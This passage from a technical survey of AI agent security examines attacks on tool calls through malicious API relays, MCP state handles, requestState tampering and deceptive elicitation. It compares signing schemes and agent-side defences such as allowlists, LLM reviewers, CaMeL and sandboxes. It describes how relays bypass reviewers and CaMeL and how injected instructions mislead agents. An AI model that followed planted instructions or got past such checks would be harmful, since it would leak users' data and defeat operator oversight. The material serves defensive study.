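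The paper also proves that this approach, like any permission check that ignores the content and quantity of data, cannot prevent a leak to a destination that is both permitted and visible to the attacker. For example, the user may want the agent to post a summary in a channel that an outside contractor can read. The agent needs permission to post there, and it could include the contract in the post. Preventing this requires checking what the agent posts as well as where.

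### Requests for user input

The July 2026 revision of MCP changed how a server gets information from the user during a call. Earlier versions let servers send requests to the client over an open connection. Under the new pattern, which Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) specifies, a mail server that wants confirmation before deleting three messages does the following:

1. The client sends the server a call to delete the messages.
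2. The server returns a result marked `input_required`, with a question for the user and usually a string called `requestState`, which records where the operation stopped.
3. The client shows the question to the user and collects the answer.
4. The client sends the original call again, adding the answer and an exact copy of the string.
5. The server deletes the messages or asks for more information.

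The Agentic AI Foundation points out that every such prompt now traces back to something a user or agent started. This prevents a server from interrupting the user at arbitrary times. However, a malicious server can wait for an ordinary call and then send the user a deceptive question.

When a server asks the user a question, Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires the client to show which server is asking and let the user decline. Servers must request passwords and keys through a web page rather than a form, though a malicious server can ignore that rule. The client must show the page's full address and get the user's consent before opening it.

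An attacker could exploit the web page by starting to connect an outside account to their own profile on an honest server, then tricking another user into opening the link and completing the login. The attacker's profile would then have access to the victim's account. To prevent this, the server must check that the person who completes the login is the one who started the connection.

A server can also use the new pattern to request text from the client's model, a feature called sampling. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests of the older protocol, attacks through sampling succeeded 67.2% of the time. None of the three host applications they examined marked sampling requests as coming from a server. The July revision deprecates sampling, but deprecated features remain in the Model Context Protocol for at least twelve months.

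The `requestState` string needs protection because the server's own record of the operation passes through the client. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a server that stores the step number and the files to delete in this string. A dishonest client changes step 1 to step 2 and substitutes another file. The server then treats the deletion as confirmed by the user and deletes the wrong file. The substituted file is the more serious problem, especially if the server checked permissions only in the first round. The client could have faked the confirmation without changing the string, by answering "yes" for the user.

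Servers must treat the string as attacker-controlled. If it affects authorization, access to resources or business logic, they must protect it with a message authentication code or an equivalent. They "should" also include the user, the original request and an expiry time in the string. A server that leaves these out could accept a genuine string from the wrong user.

### State handles

MCP previously let a server keep information between calls in a session, identified by a value in an HTTP header. The July revision removed sessions. To keep information between calls, a server can now return a handle, a short string that the model includes in later calls. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a shopping basket, where a tool called `create_basket` returns `bsk_a1b2c3` and the model passes this value to `add_item` and `checkout`.

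Handles solve the problem of session length varying between clients. ChatGPT, for example, started a new session for every tool call. Handles also let several agents share one basket while each uses its own browser.

But the handle is now part of the conversation, so it can end up in chat logs, prompts to other agents and the traffic that a relay reads. In an attack that Model Context Protocol calls state handle hijacking, an attacker obtains or guesses a handle and sends it to the server in their own call. If the server does not check who owns the handle, the attacker can read or change the owner's data.

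The best-practices document says servers must not treat possession of a handle as authentication. They should tie each handle to the user named in the verified access token and make handles hard to guess. Servers without authentication cannot check who owns a handle, so anyone who has it can use it. For these servers, Alexander recommends handles with at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime.

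An ownership check also does not stop a planted instruction from making the model use the wrong one of the user's own handles. If a developer has handles for a test database and a production database, the server will accept either. An agent tricked into using the wrong one is again a confused deputy, even though no attacker has stolen a handle.

### Do these changes shift security duties to developers?

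In the opinion article *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) warns that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to endpoints and developers. Kale argues that an attacker who can read or insert a handle through prompt injection has a valid credential. Two security vendors made similar arguments before the final release: Akamai in *The New MCP Specification* (Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri) and Backslash in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready* (Pik, 2026). Both companies sell products that address the risks they describe.

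MCP's documentation covers most of these dangers, but some of its rules are only recommendations:

| Danger | Safeguard | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses another user's handle | Do not treat possession as authentication | Must not |
| | Tie the handle to the authenticated user | Should |
| A client changes `requestState` | Protect its integrity if it affects access or business logic | Must |
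| Someone reuses another user's `requestState` | Record and check the user, request and expiry time | Should |
| A server asks the user a deceptive question | Show which server is asking and let the user decline | Must |

Kale is right that server developers have to do much of this work. The protocol does not distinguish a handle from any other string, so a client or gateway has no standard way to recognize one and enforce a rule about it. Zavodchik and colleagues also observe that the specification requires `requestState` to be protected but does not prescribe a method.

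Still, the old sessions gave less protection than the warnings suggest. Pik's comparison describes session IDs as bound to the user and validated centrally. But according to Alexander, the official Python SDK matched requests to sessions by ID alone, so any other authenticated user with a leaked ID could take over the session. Few servers had session-based protection to lose. Alexander reports an automated survey of 1,000 randomly chosen repositories of open-source MCP servers, in which 90.0% made no use of the session ID in their own code and only 2.5% stored application data under it.

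The headline of Kale's article is too broad, because a stolen handle is useless to another user if the server checks who owns it. The headline is accurate for servers that skip this check and for the many that have no authentication.

### Illustration: three relays in a row

A relay that inserts a tool call can use any permission the agent holds, so each additional relay is another party that could misuse all of them. Nine of the 428 relays in Liu and colleagues' market sample injected code, a rate of about 2.1%. If each relay in a chain independently had this rate, p, the chance of at least one injector among n relays would be:

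1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For three relays, this gives 1 − (1 − 9/428)³, or about 6%. For five, it gives about 10%.

The relays in a chain may not be independent, since they can share an operator, a supplier or the same vulnerable software. The chance that a three-relay chain contains at least one injector would be 2.1% if all three relays always behaved alike, and 6.3% if no chain ever contained more than one injector. Assuming independence therefore gives a figure close to the 6.3% maximum.

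The 2.1% rate is more doubtful, because the sample was not random and the tests could have missed some injectors. A relay also counted as an injector if another relay behind it had altered the call. The 2.1% may therefore already cover whole chains in some cases, and applying it to each relay separately would then count the same risk more than once. The 6% is also not the chance of an attack on any particular task, because an injector may not alter every call.

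## Signatures that tie a call or a server to its origin

If the model provider signed each tool call, the agent framework could detect a change however many relays had handled the message. MCP servers could similarly carry a signed statement of who they are and what they may do. Both defences work only if one side signs and the other checks the signature.

### Signatures in email and HTTP

Intermediaries can alter email too, since a message may pass through several mail servers. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) addresses this with a signature from the sender's domain. The sending server hashes the body, signs the hash together with selected headers such as the sender and subject, and adds the signature to the message. The receiving server looks up the domain's public key in DNS and checks the signature. Intermediate servers can read the message and add headers without invalidating the signature.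 DKIM can also ignore harmless differences such as extra spaces, but a mailing list that adds a footer usually invalidates the signature.

A relay can defeat DKIM by removing the signature. The receiver then has an ordinary unsigned email, and nothing in DKIM itself indicates that the sender had signed it. A later standard, DMARC, lets a domain's owner publish instructions for handling mail that fails authentication checks.

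HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421) apply a similar method to web requests and responses. The signer lists the parts that the signature covers, such as the method, the address and certain headers. To cover the body, the signer includes a header with a hash of the body's exact bytes. Guan (2026) notes in *AEX*, a proposal for signed model responses, that such signatures survive only changes to parts the signer deliberately left uncovered.

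Tool calls are in the response body. A relay that parses the JSON and writes it out again may change the order of the fields or the spacing, which changes the hash of the bytes even though the meaning of the call stays the same.

### How sign-c signs a tool call

Luo and colleagues designed sign-c to detect the response rewriting they had demonstrated while accepting a relay's harmless reformatting. It uses a signer at the model provider's end and a shim, a small program that runs beside the agent. Neither the agent nor the model needs to change.

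1. The shim signs the agent's request and sends it through the relay. The signer checks this signature before the request reaches the model.
2. The model responds. The signer reduces the response to the parts that determine what the agent will do: the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and the finish reason, which is the flag showing why the model stopped.
3. The signer writes these parts in a canonical form and hashes them. It combines the hash with a hash of the request, the session and the turn, and signs the result.
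4. The relay forwards the response and the signature.
5. The shim repeats the calculation with the request it sent and the response it received. It passes the call to the agent only if everything matches.

In symbols, the signer computes

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩ and σ = Sign_sk(b)

and the shim accepts the response only if

Vrfy_pk(b, σ) = 1 and b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q′)), H(κ(c′))⟩

where:

- s is the session and t is the turn within it.
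- q is the request that reached the signer, and q′ is the request the shim sent.
- c is the part of the response that the agent will execute, as the model produced it, and c′ is the same part as it reached the shim.
- κ (kappa) is the function that puts a message in canonical form.
- H is a hash function.
- b is the binding, the set of four values that the signer signs.
- sk is the signer's private key and pk the matching public key.
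- σ (sigma) is the signature, and Vrfy returns 1 if it is valid for b.

Without the session and turn, a relay could save a genuine signed call to delete a file and replay it a week later. The hash of the request prevents a relay from pairing a genuine response with a different request.

The signature does not cover the text that a person reads, so a relay could still change the explanation that comes with a call or add a sentence asking the user to run a command by hand. Some agents execute code that the model writes in its ordinary text, and for them the canonical form would have to include that code.

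### A reordered call and a changed call

Suppose the model calls a tool to post a summary to the events channel. The relay might deliver the call in either of these altered forms:

```
Signed by the provider:
{"id": "call_7", "name": "post_message",
 "arguments": {"channel": "events", "text": "Invoice due 3 May"}}

Reordered by the relay:
{"name": "post_message", "id": "call_7",
 "arguments": {"text": "Invoice due 3 May", "channel": "events"}}

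Changed by the relay:
{"id": "call_7", "name": "post_message",
 "arguments": {"channel": "public", "text": "Invoice due 3 May"}}
```

One simple canonical form sorts the fields of each object alphabetically and removes the spaces between them. The signed call and the reordered call then both become:

```
{"arguments":{"channel":"events","text":"Invoice due 3 May"},
 "id":"call_7","name":"post_message"}
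```

(The line break is only for display.) The reordered call has the same hash as the original, so it passes. The changed call's canonical form contains `"public"` instead of `"events"`, so its hash differs and the shim rejects it. The relay can compute the new hash but cannot sign it without the provider's private key.

The shim also has to avoid the parser disagreements that make tool-call smuggling possible, either by rejecting repeated names or by giving the agent the call it verified instead of the bytes it received.

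### Keys and stripped signatures

A shim that accepted unsigned responses would have DKIM's weakness, because a relay could delete the signature. Sign-c uses key pinning, which means the shim is configured in advance with the routes that must have signatures and the key each one uses. If a response on a pinned route has no signature, the shim treats it as an attack and rejects it.

The relay must not be able to influence how the shim learns the key and the rule, or the relay could supply its own. Luo and colleagues offer two ways to deliver them. If the shim can reach the provider directly, it downloads them from a fixed address on the provider's domain over TLS. If all traffic has to go through the relay, the shim's developers include them in the signed installation package. Browsers similarly ship with a built-in list of websites that they may contact only over HTTPS.

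The package must then come from someone other than the relay operator, which could be difficult for users who get their access, setup instructions and software from the same seller.

When the shim pins a key, a response fails the check if its signature is missing or forged, or if it comes from a model whose key the shim has not pinned. The relay can still refuse to forward messages, but the user will notice. But the binding leaves out the fields that identify the model, so catching a switch to a cheaper model from the same provider would seem to require a separate key for each model, unless the hash of the request covers the model's name.

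The paper says a single provider or user could adopt sign-c alone. This is true of a provider, which can start signing before other providers do, but a user who installs the shim alone has no signatures to check. In the tests, the researchers ran the signer themselves, on the same relay software they used for the attack. A customer of a commercial relay cannot install a signer on the far side of it.

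### Cost and false rejections

On AgentDojo tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, sign-c added a median of 2.97 milliseconds per call, or 0.0167% of the median inference time of 17.8 seconds. Signing accounted for about two thirds of that delay, which also includes optional encryption of the message body so that the relay cannot read it. Signing and checking the request added another 0.16 milliseconds. Even if a model answered in one second, the whole delay would be about 0.3% of that time.

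Sign-c rejected every altered response, including 353 from the APPS programming problems and 58 from the Django bugs. This was expected because the attack changes a field that the signature covers. The shim also wrongly rejected none of 694 honest AgentDojo responses, which is a more informative result. In a comparison, signing the whole response did much worse because any reformatting invalidated the signature.

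Observing no false rejections in 694 responses is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.4%, if false rejections occur at random. At that rate, about one in five tasks with 50 responses would be interrupted. But real failures would probably be systematic, since a relay that reformats messages in a way the canonical form does not allow for could cause a rejection every time. The variety of relays tested therefore matters more than the number of responses. All 694 responses went through new-api, and the result covers only changes to field order and spacing.

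Sign-c may also slightly reduce how many tasks the agent completes. The agent completed an average of 80.9% of its AgentDojo tasks with sign-c, compared with 87.2% with neither sign-c nor an attack. Rejected responses could explain the difference, but so could normal variation between runs.

### Streaming and translation between providers

Luo and colleagues did not test sign-c with streamed responses that have to be reassembled, or with responses that a relay translates between providers' formats. Both are routine for relays. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes a typical relay as passing on streamed responses and offering every provider through one compatible interface. The results therefore apply most directly to relays that forward complete responses in the provider's own format.

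Streaming looks like the easier problem. The shim can join the fragments of a streamed tool call, wait for the finish reason and then check the whole call. The agent needs the complete arguments before it can act anyway. The paper suggests that providers could eventually put the signature in an HTTP response header, but headers go out before the body, when the provider does not yet know what the model will write. A streamed response would therefore need to carry its signature at the end.

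Translation is harder because OpenAI's main chat format puts a tool's arguments in a string of JSON text, while Anthropic's uses a JSON object, and the two providers use different words for the same finish reason. The signature would survive an honest translation only if the canonical form removed all these differences. Otherwise the shim would reject every translated call, and users would probably turn it off. Sign-c's encryption layer also rules out translation altogether, because a relay cannot translate a message body it cannot read.

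Guan's AEX handles these cases differently. For a stream, the signer hashes each piece with its position and then hashes the result into a running chain:

chain_i = SHA-256(chain_(i−1) ‖ H_i)

Here H_i is the hash of piece i, SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. The chain starts from a hash of the request. Adding, removing or reordering a piece changes the final value. The signer can also sign intermediate values, so a client can still verify what it has received if the connection breaks.

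In AEX, a relay that translates a response signs a receipt linking the original to the new version. The client can see who made the change. The receipt does not prove that the translation was correct, so the client must still trust the relay, although a dishonest relay would leave signed evidence. Guan tested a prototype only against simulated providers and relays.

Some relays also rewrite requests for legitimate reasons, such as adding hidden system instructions or choosing the model. *VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that a provider's signature on the response cannot show whether the relay made these changes properly. In its design, an auditor approves the relay's private rules, and a zero-knowledge proof from the relay shows that it followed the rules without revealing them. The provider also signs, which takes 3.84 milliseconds on average. With the proofs, the total delay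 is 4.08 seconds per turn if the relay chooses a model each time, or 0.11 seconds if it keeps one model for the session.

### AttestMCP

Sign-c protects the path between the model and the agent. In January 2026, Maloyan and Namiot proposed AttestMCP for the path between the agent and its MCP servers. Under MCP, a server declares its own capabilities, such as offering tools or requesting text from the client's model, and the client has no outside evidence that the server is entitled to them. AttestMCP adds a certificate, signed by an authority, that names the server and lists its permitted capabilities.

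Companies such as Anthropic, Cursor and JetBrains would run certificate authorities for their own products and recognize one another's certificates. The operator of a commercial server would prove that it controls its domain. An open-source server would be tied to its maintainer's account on a package registry. The developer of postmark-mcp could not have passed the domain check for Postmark, but could have applied for a certificate with their npm account. The certificate also covers only broad capabilities, so a server could change a tool's description without invalidating the certificate.

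Each message carries a timestamp, a random number called a nonce, and a message authentication code. The client rejects messages that are more than 30 seconds old or that repeat a nonce it has stored. It stores only the last 1,000 nonces for each server, so if more than 1,000 messages arrive within 30 seconds, an attacker could resend one whose nonce has been dropped. The paper does not explain how the client and server agree on the secret key for the authentication codes. If a gateway between them had that key, it could change a message and compute a new code.

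AttestMCP pins a server only after it has presented valid credentials. If those credentials are missing on a later connection, the client warns the user. A server that has never advertised support for AttestMCP does not trigger this warning. During the transition, clients accept unsigned servers by default and show a general warning instead.

Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios with five MCP server implementations and three models from 2024. AttestMCP lowered the attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4% and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 milliseconds once the client had stored the certificate. But the scenarios were mainly prompt injections, which signatures do not stop. Maloyan and Namiot attribute the largest improvements to labelling requests that come from servers and restricting data movement between servers.

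The result for attacks that spread between servers is also hard to interpret. Their success rate fell to 8.7%, the same rate as in the paper's separate test of a complete ban on transfers between servers, whereas AttestMCP's default of asking the user allowed 31.7%. The 12.4% may therefore describe a stricter configuration than the default. The researchers did not measure how much the certificates and authentication codes contributed on their own, or test attackers who tried to bypass AttestMCP.

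### Attested tool-server admission

Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, starts from the decision to connect. TLS does not show whether the user's organization has approved the server. In this design, which dates from May 2026, the server publishes a short signed document at a fixed address. It names the server, its publisher, its version and the sensitivity level of the data it may handle. Before using any tools, the host goes through these checks:

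1. The document describes an MCP server and has a signature.
2. The signer's key is on the host's list of trusted keys and has not expired.
3. The host's operator has authorized this signer to approve servers at the stated level.
4. The signature is valid.
5. The level is high enough for the data that the agent will send.
6. If the document lists permitted hosts, the server is at one of them.

Each organization that runs a host has to choose which keys to trust, and the software locks that list when it starts. No outside authority is necessary.

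Even when these checks pass, the host refuses any call to a tool that is not on its separate list of permitted tools. If an agent may only search mail and write drafts, a planted instruction to delete every message fails before the request leaves the machine. The list does not depend on a signature, so an operator can use it with any server.

Metere's company, Enclawed, already includes the system in its products. In the largest test, a language model invented 27,025 different tool names to get past the list and forged 14,378 documents, and the host rejected them all. These totals are weak evidence of the design's strength, because any name that is not on the list fails and the model did not have a trusted private key. A smaller set of tests was more useful because it revealed that an earlier version accepted a document presented from the wrong host. The final version correctly handled two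 valid documents and 12 invalid ones.

Enclawed also tested the system with Google's live Gmail server. Google does not publish a signed document, so the host relied on a connector that Enclawed had signed. The test showed that the tool list worked with a real service, but it did not cover the server's own attestation.

The signed document contains neither the tool definitions nor a hash of the server's code. A server can change its tool definitions and code after the host has admitted it, and Metere leaves detecting such changes to a separate monitor. The document also has no expiry date of its own and cannot be revoked online.

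The three schemes protect different parts of the path:

| | sign-c | AttestMCP | Attested tool-server admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is signed | Tool calls and finish reason, with the request, session and turn | A certificate of the server's capabilities; messages carry authentication codes | A document with the server's identity and data level |
| Who holds the root key | The model provider | Authorities run by platform companies | Signers chosen by the host's operator |
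| What was tested | Altered and honest responses through one relay program | 847 attack scenarios, mainly prompt injection | Invalid documents, forbidden tool names and one live Gmail connection |
| Premises covered | 2, between model and agent | 2, between client and server; parts of 1, 4 and 5 | Parts of 1 and 4; part of 5 through the tool list |

None of these signature schemes removes the need for premise 3, that every component reads a call the same way. They could work together, since a signed model response does not identify the MCP server and a signed server document does not show who wrote a call.

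### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid signature does not show that the signer is honest. If a provider's staff or someone who had broken into its systems changed a call before signing, sign-c would accept it. Something similar happened to LiteLLM on 21 October 2026, when the company's own release pipeline signed the malicious version 1.107.0. (The attackers in March had bypassed that pipeline.)

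The provider's signature also does not rule out that someone manipulated the model. If instructions in a web page cause a model to send a contract to a stranger, the model still produced that call, and the provider will sign it. Maloyan and Namiot attribute most of the attacks that still succeeded under AttestMCP to instructions in content the agent had retrieved legitimately.

A valid signature also doesn't show that the code is safe. About one in ten of the Django runs through an honest relay failed the researchers' security check, and sign-c would have accepted the code changes from those runs as genuine. An approved MCP server can likewise have a vulnerability or misuse a permitted tool.

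The signer's position on the path also matters. LiteLLM's *MCP Zero Trust Auth (JWT Signer)* describes a feature that signs each call as it leaves the LiteLLM gateway, so that an MCP server can reject calls that bypassed the gateway's access rules. If a relay changed the call before it reached the gateway, LiteLLM would sign the changed version.

Hardware can provide evidence of which code a relay or gateway runs. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running relays in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot normally read or alter. The processor signs a statement identifying the code running there. This approach does not require the model provider's cooperation, but the relay operator has to take part and the client has to know which code to accept.

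Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, applies the same method to an MCP gateway and acknowledges that researchers have extracted the signing keys from fully updated systems with equipment that costs less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a relay operator who owns the hardware has. The evidence would be stronger if the relay ran in a large company's data centre, where the relay's operator could not touch the processor.

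### Who has adopted signing

No large model provider appears to sign its responses in a way that customers can check. *Sign Your Outputs* (meawoppl, 2026), a blog post from March, states that no major lab does. In August, *AIRP Provenance Seal and Register* (Flores, 2026) still described model responses as text whose origin the recipient has no way to establish. In *Feature request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user suggests that OpenAI sign the response's ID together with hashes of the input and output.

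meawoppl argues that the obstacle is economic. A buyer could resell a signed legal analysis, for example, and the provider would be paid only once. This explanation is speculative and fits tool calls poorly, since few people would pay for a signed instruction to edit someone else's file. Providers may simply have little interest in making unofficial resellers safer. Luo and colleagues sent their findings and a proposed fix to affected companies, including Anthropic.

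Some smaller services do issue signed receipts. Phala's *Verify Signature* explains how to check a receipt that covers the exact bytes of a request and response, including how a stream was divided. A gateway in protected hardware signs the receipt, and the evidence about the model provider behind the gateway varies. NanoGPT's *TEE Verification* describes how a relay's customers can fetch such receipts, but only after a stream has ended. Customers who want protection and not just a record would have to make their agent wait for the receipt before it acts. The receipts NanoGPT tested were gone within a day, and customers cannot verify a stream that breaks off.

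The MCP project has not adopted signed messages or signed tool definitions. Neither was among the 36 accepted or final proposals listed in Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)* in May 2026. The July revision strengthened authorization instead. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Roadmap* (2026), published in August, does not include signed definitions among its five priorities. Proposals outside those priorities can still succeed, but they wait longer for the maintainers' attention.

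The roadmap includes finishing work on DPoP, an OAuth extension in which a client proves with each request that it holds a private key. This makes a stolen access token useless without the key. The proof covers the request's method and address but not its body, so a gateway could still change the arguments of a tool call.

Other proposals go further. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing every MCP message and complete tool definitions. Clients and servers would agree on one of five trust levels, from no verification to full mutual authentication. *MCPS* is an individual draft, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it expires in February 2027 unless Sharif renews it. *Secure Tool Manifest and Digital Signing Solution* (2026) also proposes signing tool descriptions and keeping a public log of their use.

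Companies can add some of these protections without waiting for the protocol. The specification of Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* includes message authentication codes and stored hashes that reveal changes to a tool's description or schema. Microsoft also plans a registry of MCP servers for Windows. According to Stanley's *MCP security isn't inevitable*, the registry's basic requirements include code signing. Code signing would identify the publisher of a local server's code but would not authenticate the calls the server receives.

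The MCP project may yet develop a common standard. The charter of its Security Interest Group covers signed statements about servers, which keys to trust, and how to treat tools that change after approval. The group works out requirements and passes them to the teams that write the specification. In the paper's acknowledgements, Metere mentions a companion proposal, number 2809 in the project's repository, but writes in the main text that the extension has not yet been submitted.

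## Limiting harm without the other side's cooperation

Operators, the people or companies that run agents, can check signatures on tool calls only if the provider signs them, and no large provider appears to do so. But operators can take other precautions on their own. Some shorten the path between the provider and the agent, or inspect calls before they run. Others limit the damage from bad calls that eventually get through.

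### Direct connections and self-run relays

An operator who connects an agent directly to the model provider no longer relies on a relay to forward tool calls unchanged, so premise 2 no longer applies to that part of the path. Crosley recommends a direct connection wherever possible, and switching usually means changing one address in the settings. The operator loses what the relay offered, such as one key for several providers, and users in some regions cannot connect directly. The protection ends if the address is changed again, which a malicious settings file could do in Claude Code. A direct connection to the provider also does not cover MCP gateways and servers.

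Operators who run their own relay keep the convenience of using one. The relay can still alter calls, so premise 2 still holds, but the operators have to trust their own staff and the relay's software instead of a stranger. That software needs constant attention. In April 2026, LiteLLM fixed CVE-2026-59823, a flaw that let a user send provider requests to any host. LiteLLM rejected two parameters that could contain an address, but a user could put the address in a third. In August, the developers fixed CVE-2026-84377, which existed because their list of forbidden parameters was still incomplete.

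Installing updates promptly gives only partial protection. On 1 October, Crosley found that LiteLLM versions from 1.97.0 onwards were free of eleven recorded flaws, but three weeks later version 1.107.0 contained malware.

### Three defences on the agent's side

An operator who keeps a relay can inspect each tool call before the agent runs it. Liu and colleagues tested two ways to do this, along with a log for later investigation. They generated the test calls with their own scripts and did not use traffic from the relays they had bought. Crosley gives the results from the full paper:

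| Defence | Rewritten commands | Substituted packages | Attacks with hidden triggers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Append-only log | Records only | Records only | Records only | None |

The policy gate blocks any shell command that downloads from a domain, or installs a package, not on the operator's list. It stopped all 1,000 attacks and wrongly blocked about ten of 1,000 harmless commands. All the false alarms came from installers that used mirror sites missing from the list.

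The researchers then tested attackers who knew about the gate. These attackers can host the malicious file on a permitted domain, or plant a script that a harmless-looking command runs later. All of these attacks got through. Liu and colleagues call the gate "a coarse but useful filter for obvious high-risk workflows".

The gate can also fail because of how the operator sets it up. A list of domains alone would miss a misspelled package name. In Claude Code, an operator can build the gate as a hook that runs before each tool call. Crosley warns that Claude Code does not treat a crash or timeout in the hook as a refusal. A mistyped path in the settings leaves the gate off without warning.

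Anomaly screening scores each call on features such as risky shell patterns and random-looking arguments. It wrongly flags 6.7% of unaltered calls, so if a relay altered one call in 1,000, the screen would raise about 75 false alarms for each altered command it caught. At a stricter setting that allows 1% false alarms, it caught 43.5% of rewritten commands and almost none of the substituted packages. It is better suited to choosing which calls a person should review than to blocking calls automatically.

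The log records requests and responses, the relay's address, details of the TLS connection and a hash of each raw response, at about 1.26 kilobytes per entry. It does not prevent attacks, but after an incident the operator can use it to find out which sessions and credentials passed through a malicious relay. It contains responses as they arrived, so it cannot show what the model originally wrote. The operator should remove secrets from the entries and store the log where the relay cannot reach it.

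### A harder test of allowlists and reviewers

The gate's perfect score came from attacks that used an unlisted domain or package, which is what it checks for. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tested a similar allowlist against a wider range of attacks. The researchers recorded Claude Code working on three real software bugs, then replayed the sessions with one malicious tool call inserted at a random point. They wrote 400 such calls by hand, which gave 1,200 runs for each method of insertion. The methods ranged in complexity from replacing the model's whole response to generating a new one with the malicious call built in.

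The allowlist blocked between 30.8% and 44.1% of the malicious calls, depending on the method. One reason for the low rate is that 123 of the 400 calls wrote or edited a file instead of running a command, and a call that introduces a bug into a file may contain no domain or package to check. The allowlist also blocked 224 to 292 harmless calls per 1,200 runs, or about one for every four or five runs.

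The researchers also had a separate language model review each call, using a summary of the task and the agent's recent actions. The four reviewer models blocked between 39.1% and 64.4% of the malicious calls. Qwen3.6-Plus did best overall, blocking 50.8% to 64.0%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught fewer but also blocked the fewest harmless calls, about 80 per 1,200 runs, compared with up to 582 for Kimi-2.7 Code.

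The agents' own permission settings stopped none of the malicious calls in the ten configurations tested across Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, some of which included automatic review. Claude Code's plan mode relies on an instruction to the model to keep it read-only, but the relay acts after the model has answered. The built-in reviewers failed because their requests went through the same relay, as in Obsidian Security's attack on a LiteLLM gateway. The separate reviewers connected directly to their providers, and an operator who adds a reviewer should give it a direct connection too. The study did not test modes in which a person approves each call.

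### Detectors and CaMeL against rewritten responses

Many existing defences against prompt injection look for suspicious content. Luo and colleagues tested several of these defences on the same altered APPS solutions and Django fixes they used to test sign-c. They set each detector to allow at most 5% false alarms.

The best detection method was a perplexity filter, which uses a language model to measure how unpredictable a text is. It caught 30% of the altered APPS solutions and 9% of the altered Django fixes. A classifier trained to recognize prompt injection caught 2% of the APPS solutions and 9% of the Django fixes. Flagging responses at random would have caught about 5%. The other methods, including a filter on tool names and a set of fixed policy rules, caught nothing.

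In a second test, the researchers used AgentDojo tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and measured both the attacks and the agent's normal work:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 87.2%, measured without an attack |
| Delimiters around outside text | 52.9% | 71.9% |
| Repeating the user's request after tool output | 52.0% | 69.1% |
| KAD, a prompt-injection detector | 45.6% | 48.3% |
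| CaMeL | 14.5%, or 50.1% after the relay adapted | 37.9% |

CaMeL is a 2025 design for resisting prompt injection. A model writes a short Python program from the user's request before reading any outside data, and an interpreter runs the program and restricts where the data can go. At first this blocked most of the relay's attacks, because the relay was adding separate tool calls, which CaMeL does not execute. The researchers then made the relay put its action in the first line of the Python program, and the attack success rate rose to 50.1%.

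CaMeL protects the program from the data, but a relay can rewrite the program itself. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well CaMeL works against malicious web pages, the threat it was designed for. With CaMeL, the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as it did with no defense, and none of the travel tasks, which is a problem against either threat.

### Why content cannot establish origin

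Better detectors would catch more attacks, but they could not establish who wrote a call. A detector is a function D that takes the content of a call, c, and returns a verdict. If a relay sends a call c′ that is identical to one the model might have written, then

c′ = c implies D(c′) = D(c)

and the detector has to accept both or reject both. In the Django example, the relay inserted `mark_safe`, a function that Django developers use legitimately every day. A detector that rejected every use of it would also reject honest work.

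Giving the detector more context helps up to a point. A reviewer that knows the task may notice a payment nobody asked for, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor tuned to a particular code repository could catch some of their edits. But such a reviewer judges whether the call fits the task, and a relay can choose a harmful call that does. To tell a genuine call from an identical one inserted by the relay, the agent needs something the relay cannot produce, such as the provider signature in sign-c.

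### Sandboxes

An operator can sometimes limit harm without knowing where a call came from. A sandbox restricts the files, programs and network addresses that a process can reach, and it applies the same limits to every call. If an agent's sandbox contains only one project, a command to copy the developer's SSH keys fails because the keys aren't there. This holds whether a relay inserted the command, a web page misled the model or the model made a mistake. Sandboxing can therefore limit the harm when any of the five premises fails, and also when the model itself is at fault, a problem that signatures do not address.

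Coding agents benefit most. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* points out that their tools include shell commands and package installation, so a tampered call normally runs with the developer's full permissions.

A sandbox's strength depends on how it isolates the process. Many operators run MCP servers in containers, which share the host machine's operating system kernel. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, warns against relying on containers as a strong boundary and suggests adding stronger isolation with tools such as gVisor or Kata Containers.

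*Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that sandboxes need a correct policy, set in advance, for what each server may do. Sandboxes also miss malicious code that stays within its permissions. The paper proposes monitoring the servers' network traffic for signs of an attack, which could complement a sandbox.

A sandbox does not limit harm from work that leaves it. The altered Django fix does no damage until the developer merges the code and puts it on a public website. Code review and security tests are the relevant defences, and the operator needs them even if every call was genuine.

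### Limits on outgoing connections

A firewall or proxy can restrict the addresses that an agent and its local servers may contact. This makes the operator less dependent on premises 2, 4 and 5, because an altered call, a malicious update or a misused permission has fewer places to send data. The policy gate checks the text of a command, but a firewall acts on the connection, so it blocks a planted script from contacting an unlisted server even if the command that started the script looked harmless.

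A list of exact permitted domains would have stopped the malicious LiteLLM packages of March 2026 from sending out stolen credentials, unless someone had added the attackers' imitation of LiteLLM's domain. It would not have helped against postmark-mcp, because that server had to contact Postmark to send email, and Postmark delivered the blind copies.

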